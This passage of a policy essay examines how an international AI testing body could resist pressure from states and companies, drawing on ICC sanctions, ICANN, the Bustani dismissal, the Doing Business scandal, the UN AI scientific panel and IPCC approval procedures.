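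British MPs pressed Microsoft on this in February 2026, at a hearing recorded in the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told them that the court had made the decision. When one MP insisted that Microsoft had had to follow the sanction and cut Khan off, Milward answered "We did", but added that the court could switch its own users on and off. Microsoft later apologised for an inaccuracy in the evidence and asked the committee to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, which summarises a report in The Register.

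It remains unclear who cut off the prosecutor's mailbox. This makes little difference to the court's independence, because either way a government outside the court's membership caused the loss.

The court then confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source alternative, according to Digital Watch's *ICC to replace Microsoft Office with European open-source platform*. A company owned by the German federal government develops openDesk, as heise online's *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft* notes. The court thus replaced an American supplier with one controlled by another state, but Germany is a member of the court, and anyone may run and modify open-source software if the original developer drops out. By September 2026 the court had completed the switch, arranged fallback banking and health insurance, and paid salaries months in advance,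 according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026).

The court soon needed these preparations, because the United States imposed sanctions on the whole institution on 9 October 2026. Quell (2026), in *‘Piece by piece’*, reported that the sanctions cut the court off from dollars, American financial services and American technology companies, and gave businesses six months to end their dealings with it. The court can keep working for now because the US Treasury issued exemptions at the same time. One lets members pay their contributions and the court pay salaries and rent until 7 April 2027. Another, for cloud services, business software and cybersecurity, has no end date, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself*. But the State Department has said that it may adjust the first exemption depending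 on "meaningful progress" towards meeting American concerns.

Buying from European companies doesn't fully solve the problem either. ProcoliX, a Dutch cloud provider, turned down contracts with the court for fear of American sanctions, according to *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026), from the Russian trade outlet CNews. The fear is reasonable, since the National Law Review warns that a foreign company can become liable by paying through an American bank and risks sanctions if it supports the court. The EU has a "blocking statute" that could forbid European companies from complying with the American measures. The Dutch foreign minister called it the "nuclear option". It would protect the court's supplies, but it could force companies that do business on both sides of the Atlantic to break either European or American law.

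If an AI institution kept its financial reserve of 33 million in dollars at an American bank, the same kind of sanctions order could freeze the money just when the institution needed it. Spreading the reserve over several currencies and countries would reduce this danger but add a little in fees and exchange risk.

### What a testing body needs

Unlike a court, which can work with email, documents and a payroll, an institution that tests frontier models also needs large numbers of advanced chips, data centres to run them in and access to the models. A few companies and states control each of these. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, and factories in Taiwan make them with machines from the Netherlands. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold about 70 percent of Europe's cloud market, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European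 tech sovereignty*. In 2025 the United States produced 59 notable AI models and China 35, according to Stanford figures that Gabriela Ramos cites in Perfil. She adds that the US government restricts exports of advanced chips and foreign access to the most powerful models.

Renting computing power is quick only when suppliers have spare capacity. At the February hearing, Ben Richardson of CoreWeave, an American company that builds data centres for AI, said its unfilled orders had grown from $23 billion to $55 billion in one quarter. An institution that lost its supplier could have to wait behind much richer customers.

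Local data centres give a country only limited independence. Milward told the committee that Microsoft's cloud offered around 10,000 AI services, but that British customers could get only about 1,800 of them from within Britain and relied on data centres elsewhere for the rest. Even a local data centre is subject to its owner's government. Microsoft offers a version of its cloud that can run some kinds of work without a connection for a time, and it promises to defend government customers in American courts. These measures would reduce the impact of a sudden cut-off, but Microsoft would still have to obey a lawful order.

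Milward's main argument was that a company that willingly cut off its customers would not stay in business for long, and that the United States has little economic reason to damage one of its greatest exports. The cloud exemption in the October sanctions gives this some support. Peter Harrell of Georgetown University told Cybernews that he reads the exemption as an attempt to avoid strengthening Europe's campaign for digital independence. But the argument works best for large customers. An international institution with a few hundred staff brings in little revenue, and its tests could cost an American developer far more than its contracts are worth.

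Dependence on others for access to models is the hardest kind to remove. If the testers use a model through the developer's servers, they need few chips of their own, but the developer can watch the tests and close the account. If they hold a copy of the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), they can continue after a dispute, though only with that version. Even an institution with its own data centre could not test next year's model if the developer or its government refused. Anyone can download an open model's weights, so the institution needs nobody's permission to test it, but developers often keep their strongest models closed.

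Only a legal duty would change this. Member states could require developers in their territory to hand over new models for testing, and could also make testing a condition of selling a model in any member's market. If a state left, its developers would no longer have to hand over every new model, but they would still have to submit any model they wanted to sell in the remaining member states.

### Second sites and second suppliers

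A second cloud supplier helps only if the same event won't stop both. Suppose each of two companies has a 5 percent chance of cutting off the institution in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, such as a bankruptcy and a fire, the chance of losing both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. If both companies are American and the likely cause is a sanctions order, the chance of losing both is close to 5 percent.

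If the institution puts its chips in one country and its engineers in another, either host can stop the work, which is worse than depending on a single host. Each site has to be able to run the essential tests without the other, so the institution needs duplicate equipment and staff. Location also matters for physical safety. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) reports that attacks hit large data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 because the centres supported one side's military operations, and that the outages disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that were not at war.

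An institution that owns its chips doesn't depend on a company renting them out, but it still depends on the manufacturer. After an embargo, the chips keep working, but the institution can't replace those that fail or buy the next generation, so it gradually becomes less able to test new models. Ownership gives it time, much as a financial reserve does. But it also ties up capital in equipment that loses value quickly, when a new institution may still be saving for its reserve.

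A sensible minimum is for the institution to own enough chips to run the tests it needs to decide whether to suspend a model. Suppose the full programme needs 1,000 chips and these essential tests need 300. The institution could own 300 in each of two countries and rent the other 400. If a hostile government got one host country and the cloud company to cut off access, the institution would still have 300 chips in the other country. It could postpone general research and continue the essential tests there, provided the staff could enter the building and had the models.

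Poorer members may be able to host one of these sites together. Stauffacher proposes regional computing centres under shared governance, modelled on CERN, mainly so that developing countries can adapt AI to their own languages and needs. A testing institution could rent part of such a centre and become a steady customer. But the centre would need the same imported chips, as well as reliable electricity, which many of these countries don't yet have.

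### How the US gave up its role in internet naming

States sometimes give up this kind of control voluntarily. Every internet address that ends in .org or .fr depends on the root zone, a central file that lists where to find the directory for each ending. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit company in California, managed changes to this file under a contract with the US Department of Commerce. ICANN checked each request, the department approved it, and Verisign, a company in Virginia, edited the file. The American government could have refused a change to another country's domain or given the contract to someone else.

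In March 2014 the US government announced that it would give up this role if internet users, companies and other groups agreed on a replacement. The plan had to keep the system secure, stable and open, and could not hand control to another government or to an intergovernmental organisation. Over the next two years working groups wrote new rules that let representatives of the users, companies and other groups reject ICANN's budget or remove its board. Four American states sued to stop the transfer, but a federal judge in Texas refused to block it, and the contract lapsed on 1 October 2016.

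ICANN was well prepared for this because it already ran the system and got most of its money from domain name fees, so it did not have to replace government funding. The technical work continued as before. The main change was that the Commerce Department no longer had to approve each edit.

ICANN still depends a good deal on the United States. It is a California company, subject to American courts and sanctions law, and may need a US Treasury licence to deal with people in a sanctioned country. Verisign still edits the root zone, now under a contract with ICANN. Ending the American government's role in each decision took two and a half years and required that government's cooperation. An AI institution could gain similar independence over its test results but still need an American export licence to receive more chips.

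## Leaders, staff and scientific experts

A government that can't cut off an organisation's money or chips may still be able to influence the people who work there. It can delay a director's appointment or lobby for a director's removal. It can also lend staff who expect to return to government jobs at home.

### The duty to take no instructions

Article 100 of the United Nations Charter prohibits such influence. The Secretary-General and staff must not "seek or receive instructions" from any government or other outside authority, and each member state promises not to try to influence them. Staff swear an oath to the same effect. UN Today's *The UN must be impartial to the parties* quotes a staff regulation that describes their responsibilities as "not national but exclusively international".

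Officials may still listen to governments. Suppose a minister phones the head of an AI testing body to argue that a test of her country's leading model is unfair. The head can listen to her and change the test if her argument is sound, but he breaks the rule if he changes it because she told him to. Outsiders may not be able to tell why he changed it unless he keeps a record of the call and gives written reasons.

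The *UN Charter* has no specific penalty for a state that breaks its promise, so officials' protection depends on their terms of employment, starting with how they are appointed. Under the Charter, the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council, where five states have a veto. In 1996 the United States used its veto to deny Boutros Boutros-Ghali a second term, which the other 14 members of the Council supported. If an organisation chooses its head by consensus, every member has a veto. According to Third World Network, the WTO could not appoint Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala until the United States dropped its opposition after the 2020 presidential election.

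A fixed term protects a leader only until renewal comes up, because a leader who wants a second term has a reason not to offend whoever can block it. A single, non-renewable term of, say, seven years would remove that reason, but members would be stuck with a weak leader for longer. They would also need a way to dismiss a leader for serious misconduct, and the leader would need a way to appeal. National courts usually can't hear such cases because international organisations have immunity. Most organisations therefore accept the jurisdiction of an administrative tribunal, a court for disputes between an organisation and its officials.

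Staff on loan are harder to protect from pressure by their own government, which may pay them and often decides what job they go back to. In the 1990s the UN's peacekeeping department relied heavily on military officers whom governments lent free of charge. Many came from countries rich enough to pay for them, and developing countries objected. In 1997 the General Assembly told the Secretary-General to phase out the practice, with exceptions for very specialised skills and temporary emergencies.

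An AI institution would be tempted to borrow staff in the same way, since many of the people who can test frontier models work for national institutes. It could pay these testers itself, fix the length of each loan so that the home government couldn't recall them early, and bar them from working on models made in their own country. The last rule would leave a small team short of testers. If three of its 12 cyber experts were on loan from the country that makes most of the models, those three couldn't work on most of what the team had to test.

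### Which countries get the senior posts

The UN Charter requires the organization to recruit staff for efficiency, competence and integrity, while also considering geographical spread. In *Who Runs the International System?* (2019), Paul Novosad and Eric Werker recorded the nationalities of the most senior officials in the UN Secretariat over about 60 years, then used statistical models to find which characteristics of a country were associated with a larger share of the posts.

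Small, rich democracies such as the Nordic countries were the most over-represented in senior posts. Democracy, investment in diplomacy, and economic and military power all predicted how many posts a country held, even after Novosad and Werker allowed for differences in competence and integrity between countries. Countries' shares of these posts also changed slowly.

These results show who held the posts, but not how they got them. A country with many diplomats may lobby harder or have more people with the right experience. Nationality is also a poor guide to behaviour, since a Norwegian official may ignore Norway's wishes, as Article 100 requires. Still, if a founding treaty's only hiring rule is merit, the most senior posts will probably go to people from the countries that already have the most influence. A limit on how many senior officials may come from one country would be easy to check.

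### The removal of José Bustani

In 2002 a campaign by one member state ended José Bustani's term as Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body that checks whether states are destroying these weapons. Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, had held the post since 1997 and was the first to do so. In May 2000, a year before his first term was due to end, the members had renewed it by acclamation until May 2005.

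According to the Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232*, the American representative gave Bustani a list of criticisms on 28 February 2002 and asked him to resign. The United States accused him of poor financial management, a lack of transparency, neglect and destroying staff morale. The OPCW later told the tribunal that some members already doubted his management in 2000 and had renewed his term only because there was no other candidate. Bustani answered the charges and blamed political pressure. He has long maintained that the United States wanted him removed because he was trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which could have led to OPCW inspections there before the 2003 war.

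In March the United States asked the OPCW's Executive Council to call for Bustani's resignation. The motion needed the votes of two-thirds of all 41 members, or 28, and got 17, with five against and 18 abstentions. The United States then requested a special session of the Conference, where all member states sit and abstentions don't count. On 22 April the Conference dismissed him by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions. The 48 states that voted to dismiss him cast 87 percent of the votes that counted, but his supporters and the abstainers together outnumbered them, so the motion would have failed under the Council's rule.

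Bustani appealed to the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears staff cases for many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no power over the case because the dismissal was a political decision and the Director-General was not a "staff member". It also pointed out that he had not gone through the internal Appeals Council. The tribunal rejected all three arguments. It noted that the Appeals Council had been under Bustani's authority and that his successor would have made the final decision on his appeal.

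In July 2003 the Administrative Tribunal set the dismissal aside. It reasoned that if members could end a leader's term whenever they liked, officials would be exposed to pressure and political change. Grave misconduct might justify dismissal, but only after the official had been able to present a defence to an independent and impartial body. The Conference had offered no such procedure and had cited only a vague "lack of confidence". The tribunal did not decide whether the American charges were true, or whether the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions, as Bustani claimed.

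Under the judgment, he received the salary he would have earned until May 2005, less what the OPCW had already paid him for leaving, plus €50,000 for moral injury. He had asked for €1 million, which he promised to give to the organisation's programme for developing countries. The OPCW paid this compensation, so its members shared the cost of a dismissal that one of them had led.

Bustani did not ask for his job back, and his successor had been in office for about a year. The judgment could not undo the effect on other officials, who had seen a Director-General lose his post less than eight weeks after a large contributor asked him to resign. The ruling gives future leaders a precedent, but the prospect of later compensation may not do much to reassure a director who fears imminent dismissal.

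An AI treaty could give the institution's head a right to a hearing before an independent panel, require a vote of two-thirds of all members for dismissal, and delay the dismissal until a tribunal has ruled. It should also name the tribunal, as UNESCO did in its Director-General's contract in 1999. The OPCW made a serious counterargument, that an organisation can't work well under a leader its members no longer trust.

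The legal commentary *Casenote* points out that the head of an organisation has a political role as well as a job. A tribunal can protect that person's job but can't make governments cooperate with them.

### The Doing Business rankings

Pressure can also come from an organisation's own leaders. For years the World Bank published *Doing Business*, which ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Governments cared a great deal about their rank. In 2021 the bank hired outside lawyers to find out why some of the data had changed. Their report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), is based on about 80,000 documents and more than three dozen interviews.

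In October 2017 the World Bank's *Doing Business* team had finished a report that ranked China 85th, seven places lower than the year before. China had improved, but the countries near it in the ranking had improved more. Chinese officials had complained repeatedly about the ranking, and the bank's leaders were in sensitive negotiations with China and other members over increasing the bank's capital.

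Aides to the bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the team to test how adding Hong Kong's data to China's would affect China's ranking. China would have risen to 70th. According to the inquiry, Kristalina Georgieva, then the bank's chief executive, rejected this for political reasons and asked for another solution. The team also considered using the better result from Beijing or Shanghai instead of their average, but this would have helped other countries too.

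In the end a few team leaders searched for data points that were open to "reasonable question" and could be changed with little effect on other countries. They changed three, including the credit China received for a law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about the effect of that law, and no other country had one like it. The changes raised China's score by nearly one point and returned it to 78th, its rank the previous year.

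The inquiry also found improper changes in the 2020 edition. The team raised Saudi Arabia's score so that it would overtake Jordan at the top of a list of the most improved countries. It also left out reforms by Azerbaijan that its own internal audit had largely confirmed. The lawyers attributed these decisions to Simeon Djankov, who then directed the bank's work on development economics. He said that it was correct to leave out Azerbaijan's reforms and that senior officials responsible for the Middle East had prompted the change for Saudi Arabia. The officials denied prompting it.

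Georgieva was head of the IMF by the time the report came out. In a statement published by the IMF (2021), she said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the report's findings about her. The IMF's board expressed full confidence in her after a review that "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role, according to Kurtenbach (2021), in *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated*. Kim told the investigators that his aides might have mistaken his wish to be informed for an instruction. The investigators found no proof that he had ordered the changes, and did not accuse Chinese officials of wrongdoing.

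Staff reported the irregularities internally in June 2020, and the World Bank paused the next edition. It released the inquiry's findings and ended the publication in September 2021. By then the ranking had been wrong for nearly four years. Several employees told the lawyers that they had feared losing their jobs if they objected. Those on short contracts were the most afraid, and some of them would have had to leave the United States if the bank had not renewed their contracts.

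### What this means for testing AI

A body that tests AI models would make many small judgments like the one about China's loan law. Suppose the limit is one working piece of attack code in 1,000 attempts, and a model produces three pieces, two of which run only after the tester corrects a typing error. The model passes only if the testers don't count those two as working. Either decision is defensible, but the testers should make it before they learn whose model it is.

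The simplest protection is to write the rule down before the test and have someone who doesn't know the developer apply it. For *Doing Business*, Machen and colleagues recommended written procedures, regular outside audits and keeping the rankings within the team until the report was final. For AI tests, the institution could also log every change to a score, who asked for it and why. Outside researchers could check the grading of ordinary questions, but the institution would have to keep dangerous answers confidential.

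Rankings create unnecessary pressure because a country or company can fall several places without getting worse. An AI institution could instead publish only whether each model met a fixed standard. This would remove disputes over how to rank models that passed comfortably, but developers whose models fell just below the standard would press the institution even harder.

The institution should also avoid selling advice to those it tests. The World Bank earned money by advising governments on reforms, including some that counted toward their *Doing Business* rankings, and better rankings made the advice look successful. Many employees told the inquiry they saw this as a conflict of interest. An AI institution that helped a company repair its model for a fee would have a similar reason to pass the repaired version. If poorer members need that help, a separate team with its own budget could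 provide it.

### The UN's scientific panel

Article 100 covers the UN's leaders and staff, but the UN takes much of its scientific advice on AI from outside experts. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and sets its rules. The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in their personal capacity. It assesses existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of civilian AI and must publish a summary report every year, but it may not prescribe policy.

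Candidates applied through an open call in September and October 2025. The United Nations' *FAQ* reports more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, or about 65 for each seat. Governments could also nominate people, and the Secretary-General had to give these nominations "due consideration". The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's technology office reviewed the candidates, according to the Inquirer. The Secretary-General then proposed a single list of 40 names, chosen for expertise and a balance of regions, disciplines and gender.

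No more than two members of the UN's scientific panel on AI may share a nationality or an employer, and UN employees can't join. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* shows that Germany and the United States each have two members. The cap greatly reduces the influence of the leading AI states. Institutions outside the United States and China produced only 13 notable models in 2025, according to figures from the panel's report quoted in The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. But citizens of those two countries can hold at most four of the 40 seats. Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue* warns that the cap may exclude excellent researchers. That probably matters little for a panel that reviews published work, but it would matter more for a body that had to run its own tests.

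Candidates must disclose to the UN any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep these disclosures up to date. The resolution doesn't say who may read the disclosures or which interests disqualify someone, and it doesn't require members to stay out of discussions in which they have an interest.

On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions. The United States, which had asked for the vote, and Paraguay voted against. The United States called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The US delegate also criticised the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members, the Inquirer reported.

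Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to Russian state institutions and a role in managing a state-owned bank. It could not vote against him alone because the Assembly voted on the whole list. Separate votes would have let Ukraine oppose only him, but they would also have let governments remove scientists whose findings they disliked. An independent committee that reviewed nominees' conflicts of interest before the vote could have addressed Ukraine's concern with less of that risk.

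The vote is evidence of some independence, since the panel began work over the objection of the country with the most powerful AI industry. The panel's future is less secure, because the Assembly may reconsider its terms of reference at the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, before the members' terms end in February 2029. The panel also has to work within existing UN resources and voluntary contributions, and donors must make their contributions public.

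Britain urged the AI panel's members to agree on procedures for writing reports and handling disagreements, which the resolution had left open, and to publish them. In the IPCC and the equivalent body on biodiversity, a plenary of governments sets such rules, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains. The AI panel has more freedom, and the UN does not review or approve its findings. But outsiders can't check whether the panel has followed its procedures unless they can see them.

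The members first met on 3 March and elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, as co-chairs. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The members had less than four months to produce the preliminary report, which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published on 1 July. The report covers seven areas, from the state of the science to human rights. Its central warning is that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

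Ressa said the panel had included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This standard makes the warnings harder to dismiss as the view of a few alarmed experts, but it could delay a warning about a new danger when few researchers have seen the evidence. The panel says that by the time evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. It can publish short thematic briefs between annual reports, and could use them to describe early evidence and how far its members disagree.

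Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, argue that the report leaves open how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. The criticism is fair with regard to the panel's procedures. The panel could publish its working methods and conflict-of-interest policy in its next annual report, due before the Global Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027.

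### A report under one chair

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which began under a single government. Britain announced it at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 and commissioned him to lead it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. An international panel of experts advises him, but he is responsible for the text. The British AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

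| | UN scientific panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | General Assembly resolution | British government initiative |
| Choice of leaders | The 40 members elect the co-chairs | Britain commissioned the chair |
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of civilian AI | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to reduce the risks |
| Secretariat | UN technology office, with ITU and UNESCO staff | AI Security Institute |

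A chair with one sponsor can move quickly. An interim version of the Safety Report came out in May 2024, six months after the announcement, and the first full report followed in January 2025. The UN panel published its preliminary report ten months after the resolution that created it, and that resolution had taken years of discussion. The Safety Report can also cover the technical evidence in more depth because its subject is narrower.

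The weakness of the International AI Safety Report is that Britain could stop paying for its secretariat or give the secretariat other priorities. Another government could take over, but none is required to. A reader in a country that distrusts Britain may also discount the findings, even if the scientists wrote them freely. That reader has much more reason to trust the UN panel, because 117 states voted for its members.

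Each report is only a limited check on the other while Bengio leads both. If he has misjudged a risk, both could contain the same mistake. He has 39 colleagues on the UN panel, and many other researchers contribute to the Safety Report, so neither is simply his opinion. Agreement between the reports would still be more convincing if they had different chairs.

### Independence from companies

An expert who takes no instructions from governments may still depend on an AI company. The UN Charter forbids officials from taking instructions from any outside "authority", which may not include companies. The chemical weapons treaty refers to any outside "source", which clearly includes them. An AI treaty should use "source" and apply the rule to outside experts as well as staff.

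Financial interests can put pressure on staff even when nobody gives them instructions. A researcher who leaves an AI company may keep shares worth more than she will ever earn from a public body, and their value could fall if she reports a serious flaw in the company's model. The institution could require her to sell the shares or stay away from work that affects the company, but either rule might deter her from applying.

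The UN panel's cap of two members per employer limits the influence of any one company but not of the industry. Ten companies with two employees each could fill half of the 40 seats. A second cap could limit people with a current financial interest in AI companies to, say, eight seats. It would have to include consultants and academics with company grants, or companies could get around it by funding university laboratories.

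Excluding everyone with industry experience would be a mistake, because a few companies hold much of the knowledge about how frontier models behave. Exclusion would also leave the institution dependent on those companies for evidence. Existing safety tools often rely on limited test data that companies choose to disclose, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. A panel of professors with no ties to industry could still reach the wrong conclusion if a company showed it only the successful tests.

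Company researchers could give evidence and correct technical errors without drafting or voting on the conclusions. The UN panel may already consult outside experts informally, but the resolution doesn't require it to name them. Publishing their names and comments would let readers see whether a company had persuaded the panel to soften a finding. Some experts would speak less freely on the record, so the panel might need to hear a few in confidence and disclose only which companies they work for.

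The hardest case is a tester who hopes to work for a company whose model she is judging. Companies can usually pay far more than an international organisation, and she may hesitate to fail a likely employer's model. A treaty could bar testers from joining a company for a year after they last tested one of its models. But a year is a long time in this field, and the institution probably couldn't recruit testers unless it paid them during that year.

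## Opening decisions to member states

Even independent testers can usually only recommend action. Member governments decide, and a few of them may settle the decision before the rest have read the draft. A state that first sees the text on the day of the vote can still vote for or against it, but can no longer change the wording.

### One decision from notice to review

Suppose an AI institution has 150 members, and its technical committee wants to add a new hacking test to the official list. To have a say, a small state needs to receive notice of the meeting and the draft, with all changes marked, early enough for someone at home to study them. The IPCC (2026) gave experts about seven and a half weeks (10 August to 2 October) to comment on the first draft of its next report on climate science. A draft test is much shorter, but a ministry with one AI specialist couldn't assess it in three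 days.

The state also needs access to the meeting where members change the wording, which may not be on the official calendar. Afterwards it needs a record of how each member voted or, if members decided by consensus, of who objected and why they stopped. A secret ballot like the one on ractopamine protects small states from retaliation, but it also keeps a parliament from checking how its own delegate voted.

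Written reasons let absent members judge a decision and let later reviewers check whether the reasons still hold. The WTO agreement's rules on waivers, which release a member from an obligation, are a good model. A decision to grant a waiver must state the exceptional circumstances that justify it, the conditions and an end date. If the waiver lasts more than a year, ministers must review it every year and examine whether those circumstances still exist.

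Finally, member states need a way to ask for a decision to be reviewed. A state might show that a new hacking test fails harmless models, or that the committee never circulated the final draft. The decision should normally stay in force during the review, because otherwise a state could delay any rule it disliked just by asking for a review.

### The WTO's green rooms

All WTO members are formally equal, and any of them may sit on its main councils and committees. But for years members did much of their bargaining in "green room" meetings, named after the colour of a conference room at WTO headquarters. The director-general, or sometimes a chair, invited a small group of countries to work out a compromise. *Reforming WTO Decision Making* describes this as a model of concentric circles. An inner circle reports to a larger one or directly to the whole membership, which must then approve the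 result by consensus.

A delegation outside the inner circle kept all its formal rights but received the text late. It could accept a compromise it had not helped write, or block a deal its most important trading partners supported. If it missed the final meeting, it counted as consenting. Some small meetings left no written record, so absent members had to rely on a chair's account of what the others had agreed. According to Third World Network, one ambassador complained that countries like his were expected to accept the results "as a fait accompli".

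Khor (1999) reported that 11 developing countries protested about the process in a letter to the chair of the WTO's General Council on 6 November 1999. The process did not change before the ministerial conference in Seattle a few weeks later, where the 135 members were supposed to agree on a new round of trade talks. Inter Press Service (1999) quoted a delegate joking that the only transparency was in the men's room, where the toilets had no partitions. According to IATP, an American institute for farm and trade policy, delegates from developing countries thumped tables in anger at their exclusion, and African representatives issued a statement of protest on the last day. The conference failed to launch the round, partly because of the green rooms and partly because of disputes over farming and labour standards.

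In 2000 Kåre Bryn, the Norwegian ambassador who chaired the WTO's General Council, drew up points on transparency among members, which the South Centre (2003), a think tank of developing countries, reproduces. Under these points, small meetings could continue, but members should know about them in advance, and those interested in the subject should be able to make their views known. Nobody should assume that one country spoke for another unless the other had agreed, and the organisers should promptly report the outcome to all members. In December 2002 the WTO also adopted new guidelines for choosing the chairs of its bodies, according to another South Centre paper. The choice of chair matters because a chair often decides whom to invite and what goes into the draft.

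Bryn's points were guidance, so a country left out of a meeting could complain but could not get the result set aside. Global Policy Forum says that about 23 countries took part in small "green room" meetings at the next ministerial conference, in Doha in 2001. It also says that proposals by 15 developing countries in May 2002 went unanswered. Third World Resurgence reports similar complaints from civil society groups at the 2022 conference. Both publications campaign against the WTO's way of working, so their accounts are better evidence that the small meetings continued than of how much the changes helped.

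Small meetings are hard to avoid at the WTO because 135 delegations can't draft a text together. *Reforming WTO Decision Making* therefore proposes replacing the informal inner circle with a formal consultative board, so every member would know who was negotiating. But governments would fight over the board's seats, whereas an informal group's membership can change with the subject.

### Approving climate science line by line

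The IPCC lets all its member governments take part in drafting its summaries for policymakers. When the scientists have finished a full report, governments send written comments on a draft summary. The scientists revise it, and then both sides meet to go through it sentence by sentence, passing each sentence only by consensus. Governments can demand changes, but the scientists propose the new wording, which must agree with the full report.

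The IPCC has 195 member governments, but not all attend its sessions. About 650 people from 135 countries met in Interlaken, Switzerland, in March 2023, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. Scientific co-chairs run the sessions, which delegates, authors and observers from other organisations also attend. During the pandemic the IPCC held these sessions online, and more countries attended. But Bayer, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Government Participation in Virtual Negotiations*, found that a larger delegation didn't always make a country more active.

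The main benefit of having governments approve a summary is that they are more likely to accept its findings. *Governmental Approval* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) notes that approval gives them a sense of ownership of the text. A minister can't easily dismiss a finding that her own delegate approved. But a government can also use what the summary leaves out. *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus* (Hai, 2025) describes how countries that produce fossil fuels got references to the need to phase them out removed from a summary in the IPCC's latest assessment. In 2023 the United Arab Emirates, which was presiding over the UN climate talks, claimed that there was "no science" behind demands for a phase-out. It based this claim partly on that report.

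Approval is also slow. The climate scientist Michael Mann recalls that delegates in 1995 spent two days deciding whether to call the human influence on climate "appreciable" or "discernible" before choosing "discernible", according to *Prolepsis and Rendering Futures in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Reports*. A full assessment takes five to seven years, though most of that time goes into writing the reports.

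### Whether governments dilute the science

In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) compared drafts and final versions of eight summaries from the IPCC's fourth and fifth assessments. All eight grew, by 17 to 53 percent. A longer summary can still be weaker, since a delegate can dilute a clear warning by adding qualifications. The researchers therefore also classified the purpose of each of 886 changes to one summary, on the impacts of climate change.

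The authors had made about two-thirds of these changes before the meeting, in response to written comments. Scientific rigour accounted for 18 percent of the purposes behind these earlier changes and 10 percent of those behind changes made during the meeting, while policy relevance rose from 6 to 15 percent. This suggests that governments mostly asked for explanations and for examples they could use. One of the researchers, Chris Field, had co-chaired the group that wrote this summary (Inside Climate News, *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*). He knew why each change was made, but he was also judging his own group's work.

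The clearest losses during government approval were findings that grouped countries into categories. The IPCC's 2014 summary on cutting emissions lost three figures that showed countries' emissions by region or income group, and its section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. Robert Stavins, an economist who had worked on the underlying chapter, publicly criticised how approval had changed that section. He later stressed that he had no such complaint about the rest of the report, according to Resources' *Understanding the IPCC*.

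Controversial findings can survive government approval. Large developing countries, including China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil, opposed a passage in the 2013 summary on the total amount of carbon dioxide that humanity can emit. *Changing climate change* reports that the summary's authors had heard about the opposition and prepared support for every sentence in the underlying chapter. Governments reportedly approved the passage last, and Mach and colleagues found that the text on this subject had nearly doubled in length.

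*Divergence in Climate Change Communication* (Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa, 2026) used language models to compare the IPCC's summaries for policymakers with its more technical summaries across all six assessments since 1990. The summaries for policymakers leaned towards the more severe end of the evidence but stayed within the scientists' accepted ranges. This goes against the idea that the summaries are generally diluted, but it doesn't show what governments did, because scientists might write a severe draft that governments then soften a little.

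Governments also differ in how much influence they have. *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026) examines government comments on the IPCC's 2022 summary on cutting emissions. IPCC authors accepted a government's comment more often if they worked in its country. The pattern did not appear among authors who were government officials, so Crippa and Bayer attribute it more to career incentives than to direct pressure. A survey experiment with IPCC authors did not reproduce the bias, perhaps because it made each decision traceable to one person. If career incentives are the cause, countries with many prominent scientists gain influence without asking for it.

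Hai's results suggest that large polluters usually argue over who should bear the cost of cutting emissions, but agree more often when the science is uncertain, because they can all gain from a weaker statement. Hai calls this evidence only suggestive. If the pattern holds for AI, where the evidence on severe risks is less settled than climate science, the leading AI states might jointly weaken a warning even while they compete in other areas.

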